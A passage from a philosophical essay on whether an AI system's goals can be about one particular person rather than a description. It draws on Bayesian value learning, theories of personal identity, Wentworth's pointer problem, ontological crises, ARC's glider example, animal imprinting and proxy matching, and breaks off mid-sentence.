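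The robot may be very uncertain about θ, but the game specifies that θ is H's. The robot's fixed goal is to satisfy H, much as the system that overheard the engineer had the fixed goal of doing what its engineers intended. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) explains that something has to stay fixed because a system that revises what it values must judge the revisions by some further standard, which it doesn't learn in the same way.

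But H is only a letter in a definition, and engineers have to connect it to somebody. They could specify that H is Alice or treat whoever uses the controls as H. If Carol visits and picks up the controls, the first robot doesn't take her commands as evidence about θ unless it infers that Alice asked her to give them. The second robot starts to serve Carol or, if it assumes that only one person has ever used the controls, combines the two women's choices into a set of preferences that neither of them has.

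The robot's goal can include other people through θ. If Alice most wants her grandson to be well, and θ can represent a wish about one particular boy, the robot will work for him too. But it would stop if Alice stopped caring about him, so he isn't one of its terminal values.

### Three goals that fit the same training data

Suppose Alice's daughter trains the household system by correcting it. Throughout training, the system helps only Alice, who holds the account and is kind, funny and over seventy. Call these last three traits F, and suppose nobody else in the data has all of them. Every correction then fits the goals "help Alice", "help whoever holds this account" and "help anyone with traits F" equally well. By Bayes' rule, new data multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. Here that ratio is always 1, so the odds between these goals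 are the same after ten thousand corrections as they were at the start.

Then Alice lends Beth the account for a month. One afternoon both women ask for help, the system can help only one of them, and the daughter tells it to help Alice. Suppose the chance of the daughter doing this was 0.9 if her goal was to help Alice, and 0.1 if it was to help the account holder. On the third hypothesis the chance was 0.5, because both women have traits F.

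| Goal | Probability before | Chance of the daughter's choice | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Alice | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Help whoever holds this account | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Help anyone with traits F | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

In one afternoon, the odds of "Alice" against "whoever holds this account" rose from 1:3 to 3:1, a factor of 9.

The 0.9 and 0.1 could come from a model of how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]). The number β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. With two options, the better one has a probability of 0.9 when β times the difference in expected utility is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the daughter were less reliable, the system would learn less from her choice.

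The system also has to consider what the daughter believed. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it. The daughter might likewise have meant to help the account holder and forgotten that Beth now held the account.

To distinguish caring about Alice from caring about traits F, we need an episode in which Alice loses F, such as the stroke after which she is no longer funny. If the daughter goes on caring for her as before, the third hypothesis becomes less likely. But a property theorist can fit the new data by replacing F with a longer description, such as "anyone who was funny before her stroke". As long as something in Alice's past is true only of her, some description will fit every correction that her name fits. A complete swap of Alice and Beth would distinguish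 the name from all such descriptions, but nobody could observe the swap. So a record of behaviour, however long, can't rule out every description and can only force the remaining ones to become more complicated.

There may be no fact about which goal a simple system has. Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog might have taken the ball for a fly, or only noticed something small and dark. Petersen is sympathetic to Daniel Dennett's view that nothing settles the question, though fewer answers would remain plausible if the frog had more senses and a better memory. Similarly, if a system has never had any way to tell Alice from the account holder, there may be no fact about which of them its goal concerns.

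### What it costs to name someone

A learner can still choose between goals that fit the data equally well if it prefers simpler ones. One way to make this precise is to give a goal that takes L bits to write down a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves it. Picking out one of about 8 billion people by a bare index number takes

log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 bits

Describing someone by a set of traits that only she has takes no fewer bits. If each trait halves the number of remaining people, the description needs about 33 traits, or 33 bits. "The person at this device" might take only 5 bits, because the device's location already rules out almost everyone else.

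The difference of 28 bits makes "the person at this device" about 270 million times as likely as "Alice" at the start. A few informative episodes can overcome this. If each one multiplies the odds of "Alice" by 9, as the afternoon with Beth did, then nine independent episodes multiply them by 9⁹, or about 390 million, which puts "Alice" slightly ahead. If nobody but Alice uses the device in training, there are no such episodes, and the odds stay where they started.

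The 33-bit figure also applies only if the system has to pick Alice out from everyone alive. A household system already needs an entry for Alice in its world model to predict what she'll do. If that model contains eight people, pointing to her entry takes 3 bits, fewer than the 5 for "the person at this device". (Whether the entry keeps referring to Alice as the model changes is a separate problem.) So whether description length favours the de se goal depends on what the system has already learned to represent.

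A preference for simplicity doesn't always help either. Tan and colleagues report Armstrong and Mindermann's result that such a preference can't distinguish between some hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences and the hypothesis that they are trying to frustrate them. Engineers also don't usually calculate description lengths when they train a neural network. Training may favour goals that are simple in some sense, but these needn't be the goals that take the fewest bits to describe in English.

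### Why humans care about humans

A system that learns from watching people will notice that they care a great deal about humans. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* introduces a longer discussion of what the system should conclude from this. On the de re reading, people care about humans themselves. On the de dicto reading, they care about anything that meets some condition, which humans happen to meet. On the de se reading, they care about "us", meaning whatever group they belong to.

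The writer finds all three readings troublesome. The de re reading seems to require far too great a coincidence, since people would have had to pick their own species out of all those on Earth. The de dicto reading requires the system to work out what the condition is, and it might find that AIs meet it better than humans do. This happens in the writer's fable, where AIs become the custodians of life on Earth. The de se reading is the most likely, because it requires no coincidence and fits what we know about evolution, but a system that adopted it would care about AIs.

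A commenter objects that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because a system that watches a particular human try to get a cookie learns that this human should get one, not that the system should. The writer replies that the system must also know why the human wants the cookie to resolve conflicts between his goals. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. The system describes the human's wish using its own world model, in which he has an entry like anyone else, so it turns his "I want a cookie" into a goal about him. The writer's worry applies better to a machine that copies human values as its own.

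The de re reading here is about a species, not an individual. Many things can be human, so being human is a property, and an objective that values humans gives the world the same score after Alice and Beth trade places. But the argument from coincidence also applies to individuals. Suppose a system observes a million mothers. It could conclude that each cares about one particular child, who in nearly every case happens to be her own, or that each cares about "my child", which takes one rule instead of a million names.

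This is good evidence about how mothers come to love the particular children they do, but weaker evidence about what a mother values now, because a concern that began with "my child" might since have become attached to that particular child, as a name does in Kraut's comparison. In ordinary family life, these two concerns are rarely directed at different children, so the case of a mother who learns that the hospital sent her home with the wrong baby ten years ago would be much more informative.

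### Is optimization agent-neutral?

Symons and Sanwoolu argue in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts* that current AI can't take part in close relationships, partly because of how it makes decisions. They distinguish agent-neutral obligations, which apply to everyone regardless of relationships, from agent-relative ones, which depend on who someone is to you. If a girl forgets her lunch, her mother may take it to her instead of dividing it among all the children who have none. In their view, AI can't weigh such obligations properly because its optimization is agent-neutral "even when customized to some subset of individuals", and because it measures every kind of value on one scale.

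In their example of different kinds of value, a person has promised to feed a friend's cat twice a day, and a favourite comedian is performing in a nearby city that night. She can decide how much the promise matters compared with her own enjoyment without treating them as amounts of the same thing. They point out that machine learning usually works by minimizing a single number, and that objectives with several dimensions have no natural total ordering, so a system has to combine the dimensions before it can optimize them.

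This is too strong, because a system could rank its options by promise-keeping first and use enjoyment only to break ties. It would then rank every option, but no amount of comedy would outweigh a hungry cat. Tan and colleagues also describe vector-valued utilities and argue that engineers could build useful systems whose preferences don't fit any single utility function. The number that training minimizes is the criterion for selecting the system, but by Hubinger and colleagues' distinction, the resulting system may compare its own options in some other way.

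People also have to act in the end. Petersen tells the story of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between posts at Columbia and Harvard. In Petersen's simplified version, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Choosing the weights is the hard part, and Symons and Sanwoolu are right that combining the scores doesn't determine them. But a value learner can try to infer the weights from people's choices instead of inventing them.

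The charge of agent-neutrality conflates partiality towards one person with concern for one's own. A single function can easily be partial. Suppose it gives the welfare of Nora, the girl without lunch, ten times the weight of any other child's. A whole lunch for Nora scores 10. If she shares it equally with nine others, and a tenth of a lunch does a tenth of the good, the score is 10 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so a machine with this objective brings the whole lunch to Nora.

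Still, a machine like this doesn't have the mother's goal. If every parent had its objective, they would all bring lunch to Nora, whereas her mother expects other parents to feed their own children. So "Nora's welfare" is agent-neutral in one sense, because it gives everyone who adopts it the same aim, even though it names a particular child. The mother's goal, "my child's welfare", is agent-relative and de se. A function can express this goal too if it scores centered worlds, as Lewis proposed. The household systems at numbers 12 and 14 had the same code and the same de se goal but worked for different women.

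Symons and Sanwoolu seem to concede this in one of their examples. They imagine Parentbot, a system that acts as a parent to many children at once, with each instance treating its own user as the favourite. When two children want something only one can have, their instances have to compete. If Parentbot steps in to make the results fair, no child is special to it any more. This is a serious problem for one system with thousands of children, but it wouldn't arise for a system that looked after only Alice.

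## Keeping track of one individual through change, copying and new world models

A system that looks after only Alice has to keep identifying her over time. If its objective scores the welfare recorded under an entry for Alice in its world model, the objective concerns Alice only as long as that entry refers to her. By tomorrow she will have lost some skin cells and may have had a haircut, and in ten years engineers may have replaced the whole model with a better one. Something has to keep the entry linked to Alice through these changes.

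### Pointing at one flower

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, poses this problem for a flower in *Pointing to a Flower*. In his example, a simulation of a garden computes every molecule, and at the start a user draws a boundary around one flower. The task is to write code that can list the particles in that flower at any later time, even though the flower exchanges most of its molecules, moves and grows, and similar flowers stand nearby. If the flower has rotted away, the code may return an error.

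The obvious definitions of the flower fail. It can't be defined as the set of molecules that were inside the boundary at the start, because it sheds them, or as whatever occupies the same region later, because it might move. Appearance isn't enough either, because another flower could look like the original, and the original could have wilted. Matching the DNA doesn't distinguish between plants that are clones of each other.

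Wentworth's solution depends on how much the flower affects things far away. He considers a boundary through space and time, with variables X inside it, variables Y far away, and noisy variables Z in between. The flower's shape and colour affect an insect across the garden, but the arrangement of cells in its stem doesn't, because jostling air molecules wipe out such details. The function f(X) summarises everything about X that is relevant to Y. If the boundary follows the flower, this summary can be short.

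Suppose the boundary stays put while the flower drifts away. The flower's early stages are inside the boundary, but its later stages count as far away. Since its cells keep roughly the same arrangement, the early arrangement predicts the later one, and f(X) has to include all of it. If the visible features take 100 bits to record and the inner structure takes 10,000, the summary is about 100 bits for a boundary that follows the flower and about 10,100 for one that stays put. For a boundary that jumps to the neighbouring flower at noon, it is roughly 20,000, because each flower spends part of its history inside the boundary and part outside, so the summary has to include the inner structure of both. The code should therefore start from the user's boundary and extend it through time so that any slight change to the extension would make f(X) larger.

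Wentworth also penalizes complex boundaries, since otherwise the method might select one that followed every particle the flower touched. He had no working test of the method and suggested trying it on a wave, which keeps going while the water in it changes.

The method seems to suit Alice well. The fine structure of her brain today predicts the structure of her brain next year far better than it predicts anyone else's, so the code could still identify her in Lisbon, even without a description of that structure. Similarly, Wentworth expects the veins of a flower outside his apartment to be much the same today as yesterday, though he has never examined them.

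A commenter objects that a petal is an object too, so the code can't determine that the user meant the flower. Wentworth replies that a boundary around a petal would also be a local minimum, but that the user drew the starting boundary around the whole flower. This reply is less helpful with Alice, because someone who points at her across the kitchen could mean her body or her mind, and the two never separate in ordinary life.

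Another commenter thinks that image recognition has nearly solved the problem. Wentworth answers that an image recogniser can't tell apart two flowers that look alike, and that it would stop working if the simulation's physics changed from classical to quantum. His own definition should still work, because it refers to information rather than molecules. But someone would have to redraw the user's boundary in terms of the new physics.

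### When the variable is a person

The boundary around Alice comes from somebody's world model, and the system may have a different model. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people mostly value "latent variables", things they infer instead of observing directly. For example, we care about trees and friends, which we infer from the light that reaches our eyes. Wentworth might want someone who went missing ten years ago to live happily, even if he never finds out whether she does, much as Yudkowsky's mother wants her son to be alive, not just to believe that he is.

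A latent variable belongs to a model, and the world might contain nothing that matches it. For example, somebody could value the happiness of ghosts. A machine that uses that person's model will predict badly, but in a better model the goal may no longer be defined.

An approximate match is often good enough for properties. If a system's idea of happiness differs slightly from ours, most of the people it counts as happy will still be happy. But a woman who is almost identical to Alice is still a different person. Suppose Alice's daughter also asks the system to look after Greta, her mother's pen friend in Oslo, and the system discovers that two sisters have been taking turns writing the letters. The daughter's model has a single variable for two women. "Look after whoever writes to Mum" covers both sisters, but "look after Greta" no longer has a clear referent, and learning more about them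 won't give it one.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that its variable translates into another agent's model. The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that each agent has a latent variable that explains all the dependence between the observations. The first agent's variable, Λ, is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whatever that variable is, if and only if each observation alone determines Λ. The temperature of a gas approximately meets this condition, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it.

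Let X₁ and X₂ be what a camera at number 12 records on Monday and on Friday, and let Λ be which of two equally likely women lives there. Suppose that once we know who she is, we can learn nothing more about Friday's picture from Monday's. If the two women are Alice and Carol, whose faces differ, a recogniser that is right 99% of the time reduces the uncertainty about Λ from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. The theorem allows for small errors like this. If they are Alice and Beth, who look exactly alike, neither picture reduces the uncertainty, and the guarantee fails. So the theorem can guarantee that another mind has a counterpart of our variable for Alice only if something observable distinguishes her from other people.

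Wentworth and Lorell expect whatever a changing system conserves over time to be a natural latent between its earlier and later states. For Alice, that might be her lasting memories and habits, but these are properties that Beth also has, so they don't distinguish Alice from Beth.

### When the system replaces its own model

A system can have the same problem with its own earlier goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer use its goal to decide what to do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

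De Blanc suggests translating the agent's goal from its old world model, O₀, to its new one, O₁. A map φ sends each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀, and the agent values a new state at the expected utility of the old states it maps to. De Blanc chooses φ, along with a map in the other direction, to make the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly the prediction we would have made in the original model.

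In his example, an agent believes that a corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. The best map he found sends each end to the corresponding end and splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third places. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as we'd hope. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left, the same map would have turned one target into two, giving the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5.

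De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models and not on how they label their states. This is sensible for corridors, but it can lose track of which person is which. Suppose Alice and Beth play perfectly symmetrical parts in the old model, including in their effects on the system's sensors. A map that matches the new model's Alice with the old Alice does exactly as well as one that matches her with the old Beth, so a system that worked for Alice might work for Beth after switching models.

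If the sensors are all at number 12, the symmetry disappears, and the map will match Alice with whoever plays her part in explaining what the sensors detect. That is probably Alice, but only because of her relation to this system. The method therefore preserves de se goals more reliably than de re ones. Engineers could help by keeping a log of the observations that led to each entry, so that the new model could work out whom they came from. (De Blanc himself calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.)

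Some goals also become ambiguous as a system's world model improves. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* gives the example of an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. A helpful answer has to address what he was trying to find out, perhaps whether animals can suffer, but his question could correspond to several modern concepts. "Alice" could be similarly ambiguous for a system that has never had to distinguish a person's body from her mind.

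### Gliders and the usual cause

Engineers could look inside a model for whatever usually explains their observations of Alice, instead of translating the whole model. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this idea with the game of life, a simple simulated world in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

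Scientists who don't know the rules watch two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B, and they train a model that predicts the readings. They then search the model for an argument that explains the excess, such as "a glider often forms on this diagonal, and usually nothing gets in its way". To find out whether a glider caused a new case of B firing 100 steps after A, they check whether the events in the argument happened that time.

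Other mechanisms can also produce the pattern, so the scientists check whether some argument explains nearly all of the excess in the training data, say 99.9%, without explaining the new case. If so, they flag the new case as possibly not a glider. A case doesn't count if one glider passes A and another passes B, or if a glider crashes after passing A and a new one replaces it and heads for B.

This looks like a test of whether two observations are of the same individual. If a camera sees Alice's face on Monday and again on Friday, that is usually because the same woman still lives there. If Beth replaces her on Wednesday, the two pictures still match, but for an unusual reason, so the method should flag it. But it might also flag harmless novelties. When a machine in the grid starts producing gliders, the simplest version of the method rejects them because they began in an unusual way. ARC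 hopes to solve this problem by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, but isn't sure that will work.

ARC and Wentworth disagree about copies. Wentworth thinks that if someone rebuilt a ship perfectly, down to the molecules, his method would count it as the same ship, because all the information carries over. ARC's method wouldn't count an atomic replica of a strawberry as a strawberry, because a copying machine isn't the usual reason redness, seeds and flavour occur together. ARC also gives an example closer to Alice's case, in which an AI must move a person from one place to another without killing him and putting a perfect copy at the destination.

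### Five cases and three rules

Philosophers have proposed several rules for when a later person is the same individual as an earlier one. Under a bodily rule, a later woman is Alice if her body has developed continuously from Alice's, however much of its matter has changed.

A psychological rule uses the connections that Derek Parfit described, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Two people are psychologically continuous if a chain of such connections joins them, even if few connections join them directly.

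Under Robert Nozick's closest-continuer rule, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), a later woman is Alice if she developed out of Alice closely enough and nobody else did so as closely. We have to decide how much weight to give body and mind. Here we count a copy with Alice's mind but a new body as close enough, though someone with both her mind and her original body is closer.

| What happens | Bodily rule | Psychological rule | Closest continuer |
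|---|---|---|---|
| Carol logs in with Alice's password | Carol isn't Alice | Carol isn't Alice | Carol isn't Alice |
| Alice's character changes over thirty years | Still Alice | Still Alice | Still Alice |
| A machine copies Alice and leaves her unharmed | Only the original | Both | Only the original |
| A machine destroys her body and builds one copy | No one | The copy | The copy |
| A machine destroys her body and builds two copies | No one | Both | No one |

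All three rules agree that the impostor, Carol, isn't Alice, so any mistake about her comes from the evidence and not from the rule. A password is good evidence that Alice is at the keyboard, but it isn't part of what makes someone Alice. If a system updates Alice's entry with whatever the current user does, Carol's habits will gradually overwrite Alice's, and the entry may end up describing Carol. Even if Carol learns Alice's life story by heart, she doesn't remember living it. In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman compares memories to photographs. A distorted picture of the Empire State Building is still a picture of that building because of where it came from, and a memory likewise belongs to the person whose experience left the trace. The same reasoning rules out Beth if she resembles Alice by coincidence, since none of her apparent memories come from Alice's experiences.

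Gradual change is easy for all three rules as long as each stage leads to the next. If Alice loses a random 5% of her memories and traits each year, she'll have about 21% of her present ones after thirty years (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A system that compared her with a profile from the first year might reject her, while one that updated the profile every year would recognise her throughout. Severe dementia is harder because it could break the psychological chain while her body lives on. A system with a purely psychological rule would then stop looking after her when she most needed care.

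The copying machine comes from Parfit. In his original case, a scanner destroys his body while recording every detail, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. He thinks this is about as good as ordinary survival, but under the bodily rule he dies. Wentworth's method, if it treats people like ships, gives Parfit's answer, and ARC's gives the same answer as the bodily rule. But ARC's answer depends on what is normal in the training data. If people travelled by scanner every day, no argument could explain 99.9% of the matches between Monday's Alice and Friday's without including the scanner, and the copy would probably pass.

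Parfit also imagines a newer scanner that leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. His replica calls from Mars and promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit still maintains that being replicated is about as good as surviving, though he admits this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. Velleman thinks Parfit finds it hard because the two men only resemble each other. Both have inherited memories from the man who pressed the button, but neither can inherit any from the other, so the dying man can't look forward to the replica's life as his own.

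Many people will accept the closest-continuer rule's verdict here, but under the rule, oddly, whether the woman on Mars is Alice depends on whether somebody on Earth is still alive. Nozick thought we already accept this kind of dependence for groups. If three members of the Vienna Circle had fled to Istanbul and kept meeting, they might have been the Vienna Circle, unless nine others had carried on in America. But a caretaker system that followed the rule could stop caring about the woman in front of it because of a radio message from Earth, though nothing about her had changed.

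When the machine destroys Alice and makes two copies, they can't both be identical to her, because they aren't identical to each other. Neither is the closer continuer, so on Nozick's rule Alice is gone, although either copy alone would have been her. Wentworth says his method finds several equally acceptable boundaries when one thing splits into two. A system with a numerical objective needs a definite rule for scoring the outcome. Suppose the copies have welfare levels of 8 and 6. If neither counts as Alice, the system treats the split as her death and tries to prevent it. If it adds the two levels, it gets 14 and has a reason to make more copies. If it averages them, it gets 7.

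A commenter on the flower example suggests that a program should output "N/A" in such edge cases. This seems sensible if the program only answers questions, but a caretaker that does nothing for either copy has still made a choice.

### Does the name turn out to be a description?

The property theorist can use these rules in an argument:

1. To keep track of Alice, a system needs a rule for which later person counts as her.
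2. Such a rule lists conditions that the later person has to meet.
3. So the system values whoever meets those conditions.
4. Whoever meets certain conditions is a description, so the system doesn't value Alice de re.

The argument leaves out the fact that each rule relates a later person to an earlier one. Everyone alive tomorrow will be the closest continuer of somebody alive today, so the same rule picks out Alice or Beth depending on which of them we start from. What the system values therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the general rule.

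The property theorist will reply that the starting point is a description too, such as "the woman who was at home at number 12 on 1 March". But on Kripke's account of names, which Kraut applied to love, such a description may fix what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning. Kripke's example is "Neptune", which the astronomer Le Verrier introduced for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it wouldn't have disturbed Uranus, but it would still have been Neptune.

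Whether a description fixes a name's reference or gives its meaning can change what a system does. Suppose engineers introduce Alice to one system on the evening of 1 March. It opens an entry for her, records that she was at home all day, and follows her from then on. A second system stores the description itself, so "Alice" means whoever was at home at number 12 that day. A year later, both systems learn that Alice was out until the evening and that Beth was house-sitting. The first corrects its record and keeps looking after Alice. By the second system's definition, "Alice" has meant Beth all along, so it starts looking after Beth instead.

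A better description would be "whoever this entry came from", which stays true of Alice even if the rest of the record is wrong. Kripke could answer that the first system doesn't need to represent where its entry came from, any more than people who use the name "Neptune" need to know about Le Verrier. A relation can connect an entry to a woman without being part of what the system values. The new description also isn't purely qualitative, because "this" refers to a particular entry.

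That reply keeps Alice from being reduced to a list of features, but it does not rule out Lewis's view that the system's concern is really de se, for whoever its entry came from. The swap test shows only that the objective refers to an entry. Whether it refers to Alice herself depends on what connects the entry to her, and the only connection anyone has described is her history with the system. A particularist can say that this history only fixes whom the entry refers to, while someone who holds the relationship view can say that the history is what the system values. The system's behaviour may not settle which of them is right.

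Kripke's distinction also doesn't determine which tracking rule to use. Before anyone builds a scanner, Alice's daughter can write "Alice" in the system's instructions and know exactly whom she means, even if she has never considered whether the woman who steps out of the machine on Mars would be her mother. The system will look after that woman if it follows the psychological rule, but not if it follows the bodily rule. Each rule relies on a general feature, either a shared body or a chain of memories, so the property theorist is right that features help determine whom the system serves. But they do so only together with the particular woman from whom the tracking began.

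## Whether attachments to individuals form in learning and survive reflection

A tracking rule can keep a system's entry for Alice linked to her, but training would have to make the system care about her. Animals are the best evidence that learning can create this kind of attachment, because many begin life knowing nothing about any individual and soon become attached to one.

### Ducklings and voles

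Filial imprinting is the process by which a newly hatched bird learns whom to follow. In a review of research methods, Chamberlain traces its scientific study to 1873, when Douglas Spalding described chicks following the first moving object they saw. In nature that object is nearly always the mother, but birds can also imprint on other things. Scientific American's *Newborns Can Bond to a "Mother" from a Different Species* explains that the makers of *Winged Migration* could film wild geese from ultralight aircraft because the geese had imprinted on the aircraft.

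*Is imprinting such a special case?* (1990) describes two changes in a young animal during imprinting. The animal forms an internal representation of the object it has been looking at, and this representation then takes control of the behaviour that young animals direct at parents, before a representation of anything else can. The resulting attachment is strong and exclusive. Goslings all start with roughly the same rule, which doesn't specify a particular goose, yet goslings from different nests end up following different geese.

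A gosling can't work out what its mother looks like from behind by studying her from the front. According to *Imprinting and Attachment*, a bird that recognises one individual from every side must therefore have seen her from every side and built up a composite picture. But that picture is still a description, and another goose might fit it.

Ducklings respond to quite abstract features of what they imprinted on. Takemura's *Study: Ducklings Can Think Abstractly* reports an Oxford experiment in which some ducklings imprinted on two blocks that matched in shape or colour, and others on two that didn't. When they later chose between unfamiliar pairs, they tended to approach matching blocks if their original pair had matched, and differing blocks if it hadn't. A property theorist might cite this as support, since the ducklings followed something new because of a shared feature. But the original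 blocks weren't among the choices, and a duckling attached to those particular blocks may well approach a similar pair when it can't find them.

Prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs, provide a cleaner test of preference. Williams, Catania and Carter (1992) let a female live with a male, then put her for three hours in an apparatus where she could visit him, visit an unfamiliar male or sit alone. They tethered both males so that she decided where to spend the time. Females who had mated with their partner preferred him after about six hours together, while those who had only lived with him needed about a day. Any suitable male could have become the partner, but once one had, the female no longer treated him as interchangeable with the unfamiliar male.

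This is selective attachment, and it came from a general disposition plus experience with one individual. It doesn't show whether a perfect substitute would do, because the stranger smelled different, and the female could prefer either her partner himself or any male with his smell. She presumably wouldn't react if experimenters could replace him with an exact duplicate, but that wouldn't settle the matter, since Tom didn't react either when Beth turned up for the walk. He grieved when he found out, and experimenters can't tell a vole about the exchange to see whether she would grieve too.

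### How a crude signal finds a learned concept

An animal learns its concepts during its lifetime, so its genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent its mother. Steven Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, calls this a symbol grounding problem. Some innate reaction has to get connected to the right part of the brain's huge, unlabelled model of the world. An engineer who wants to reward a system for Alice's welfare similarly has to find the part of the system's model that represents Alice.

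Jacob Cannell proposes "correlation-guided proxy matching" as a solution in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). An older, more hardwired part of the brain contains a crude detector for something important. A newer part learns much richer concepts from experience. When one of these concepts is regularly active at the same time as the detector, the brain connects the two, and the learned concept can then trigger the innate reaction.

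Cannell's example is a baby's face detector, which he thinks is hardly more than a detector of smiley faces. It will miss some faces and respond to some things that aren't faces, but it only has to be active alongside a learned concept of faces far more often than alongside a learned concept of lamps, and it will be. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes disagrees with Cannell about how complicated our innate drives are, but thinks this mechanism is very much on the right track. He says the human version of the detector responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

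Byrnes proposes a similar model of imprinting. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple image processor in a gosling's brain responds to anything that roughly resembles a mother. The resemblance must not need to be close, since goslings have imprinted on boots and boxes. Each time the processor responds, it sends a training signal to a second, learned detector, which adjusts to respond strongly to whatever the gosling is seeing. When this critical period ends, the adjustments stop permanently. The gosling is then rewarded for being near whatever activates the learned detector, for looking at it and for planning to get closer. Byrnes considers this plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the literature to know whether it is correct.

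The learned detector fires in proportion to how closely what the gosling sees matches the appearance it learned. So if Byrnes is right, the gosling is attached to anything with that appearance, and the attachment is exclusive only because nothing else nearby looks the same. A goose that looked identical to the gosling's mother would set off the detector just as well.

However, the same mechanism could attach a reaction to the concept of a person rather than to her appearance. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes parts of the brain that learn to predict innate reactions from our understanding of the world, so that the concept of a spider comes to produce a jittery feeling. A child's concept of her mother still refers to the same woman when she is in another room or has cut her hair, and an older child can understand that someone who looks like her mother is an impostor.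 If the warm reaction gets attached to that concept, the child will feel it toward whoever the concept refers to.

Byrnes's sketch of how small children react to strangers shows how learning could form attitudes to individuals one person at a time. By default, a child fears an unfamiliar adult. If the adult stays for a while and plays nicely, the child relaxes, and her brain updates its prediction for that adult. By the third visit she isn't scared of him, though she would still be scared of somebody new. The innate rule is about adults in general, but she ends up with different attitudes to different people.

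Cannell isn't trying to make an AI love anyone in particular. He would first train it to pursue "empowerment", roughly the ability to control its future, and let it learn to model what other agents want. The designers would then use proxy matching to connect those models to the AI's own utility function, so that it gradually came to act for others. In the simplest version, that function becomes a weighted average of other agents' utilities. If the weights are equal, exchanging Alice and Beth doesn't change the result. But if the crude training signal were Alice's voice, proxy matching might well connect the utility function to the AI's model of Alice. If she only ever talked to the AI through the kitchen speaker, the function might instead be connected to the speaker, much as a young bird can imprint on a boot.

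### Wanting what somebody else wants

According to Sotala (2023), in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, a system that already has a model of Alice needs very little more in order to care about her. We constantly simulate other people in order to get along with them. Two people who have to carry a table across a room can each pick the sensible end without speaking, because each can predict what the other would agree to. Sotala thinks that love, or at least part of it, consists of this simulation plus a component that makes us value what the simulated person would want.

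A man has a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. The dolls don't interest him, but when he hears that she has a new one, he imagines her pleasure and is pleased. If she had lost interest in dolls, he'd want to know so that he could stop pointing them out to her. What he wants for her changes with her tastes, but he still wants it for the same person. A particularist needs a goal with this structure, which specifies a person and aims at whatever she happens to want.

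Sotala suggests that an AI good at following instructions would already have most of the necessary machinery, since it has to predict what people would want. One reader objected that introspection is poor evidence here, because kindness may feel simple only to creatures with a lot of hidden circuitry for it. Sotala concedes that people can simulate each other more easily because their minds are similar, and that an AI's mind may not be similar to theirs. He also accepts that when humans feel kindness rather than envy or fear depends on the details of our evolution.

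The added component also has to be attached to someone. A simulation of Alice would be an equally good simulation of Beth, so the simulation alone can't determine which of them the system works for. Sotala thinks it might be easy to anchor an AI to the preferences of a particular person, perhaps by a process like the one that first anchors a child to its caregivers' wishes. He thinks the AI might then not care about anybody else. He doesn't say how the anchoring would work, but imprinting and proxy matching are obvious candidates.

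His definition also says that we enjoy the thought of someone merely existing, as well as the thought of her getting what she wants. If Beth replaces Alice and wants all the same things, our pleasure in the thought of those wants being met can continue as before, but our pleasure in the thought of Alice existing can't, at least for anyone who learns of the exchange and whose thought was about Alice.

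A value may consist of many mental elements that hold each other in place, rather than one piece that we could add to a model of somebody or take away. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) illustrates this by asking what would happen to a friendship if all your "mere models" of your friend were deleted. You might feel a flash of warmth on seeing her, but it could soon fade, with nothing to draw you back into the way you used to be together. If so, an attachment to Alice is more than an entry with a number beside it, and wiping the system's memories of her could destroy the attachment even if the entry still referred to her.

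### Named people in language models

Engineers can at least ask a language model whom it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues did something like this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models pairs of outcomes, made them choose one from each pair, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their statistical model treats the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

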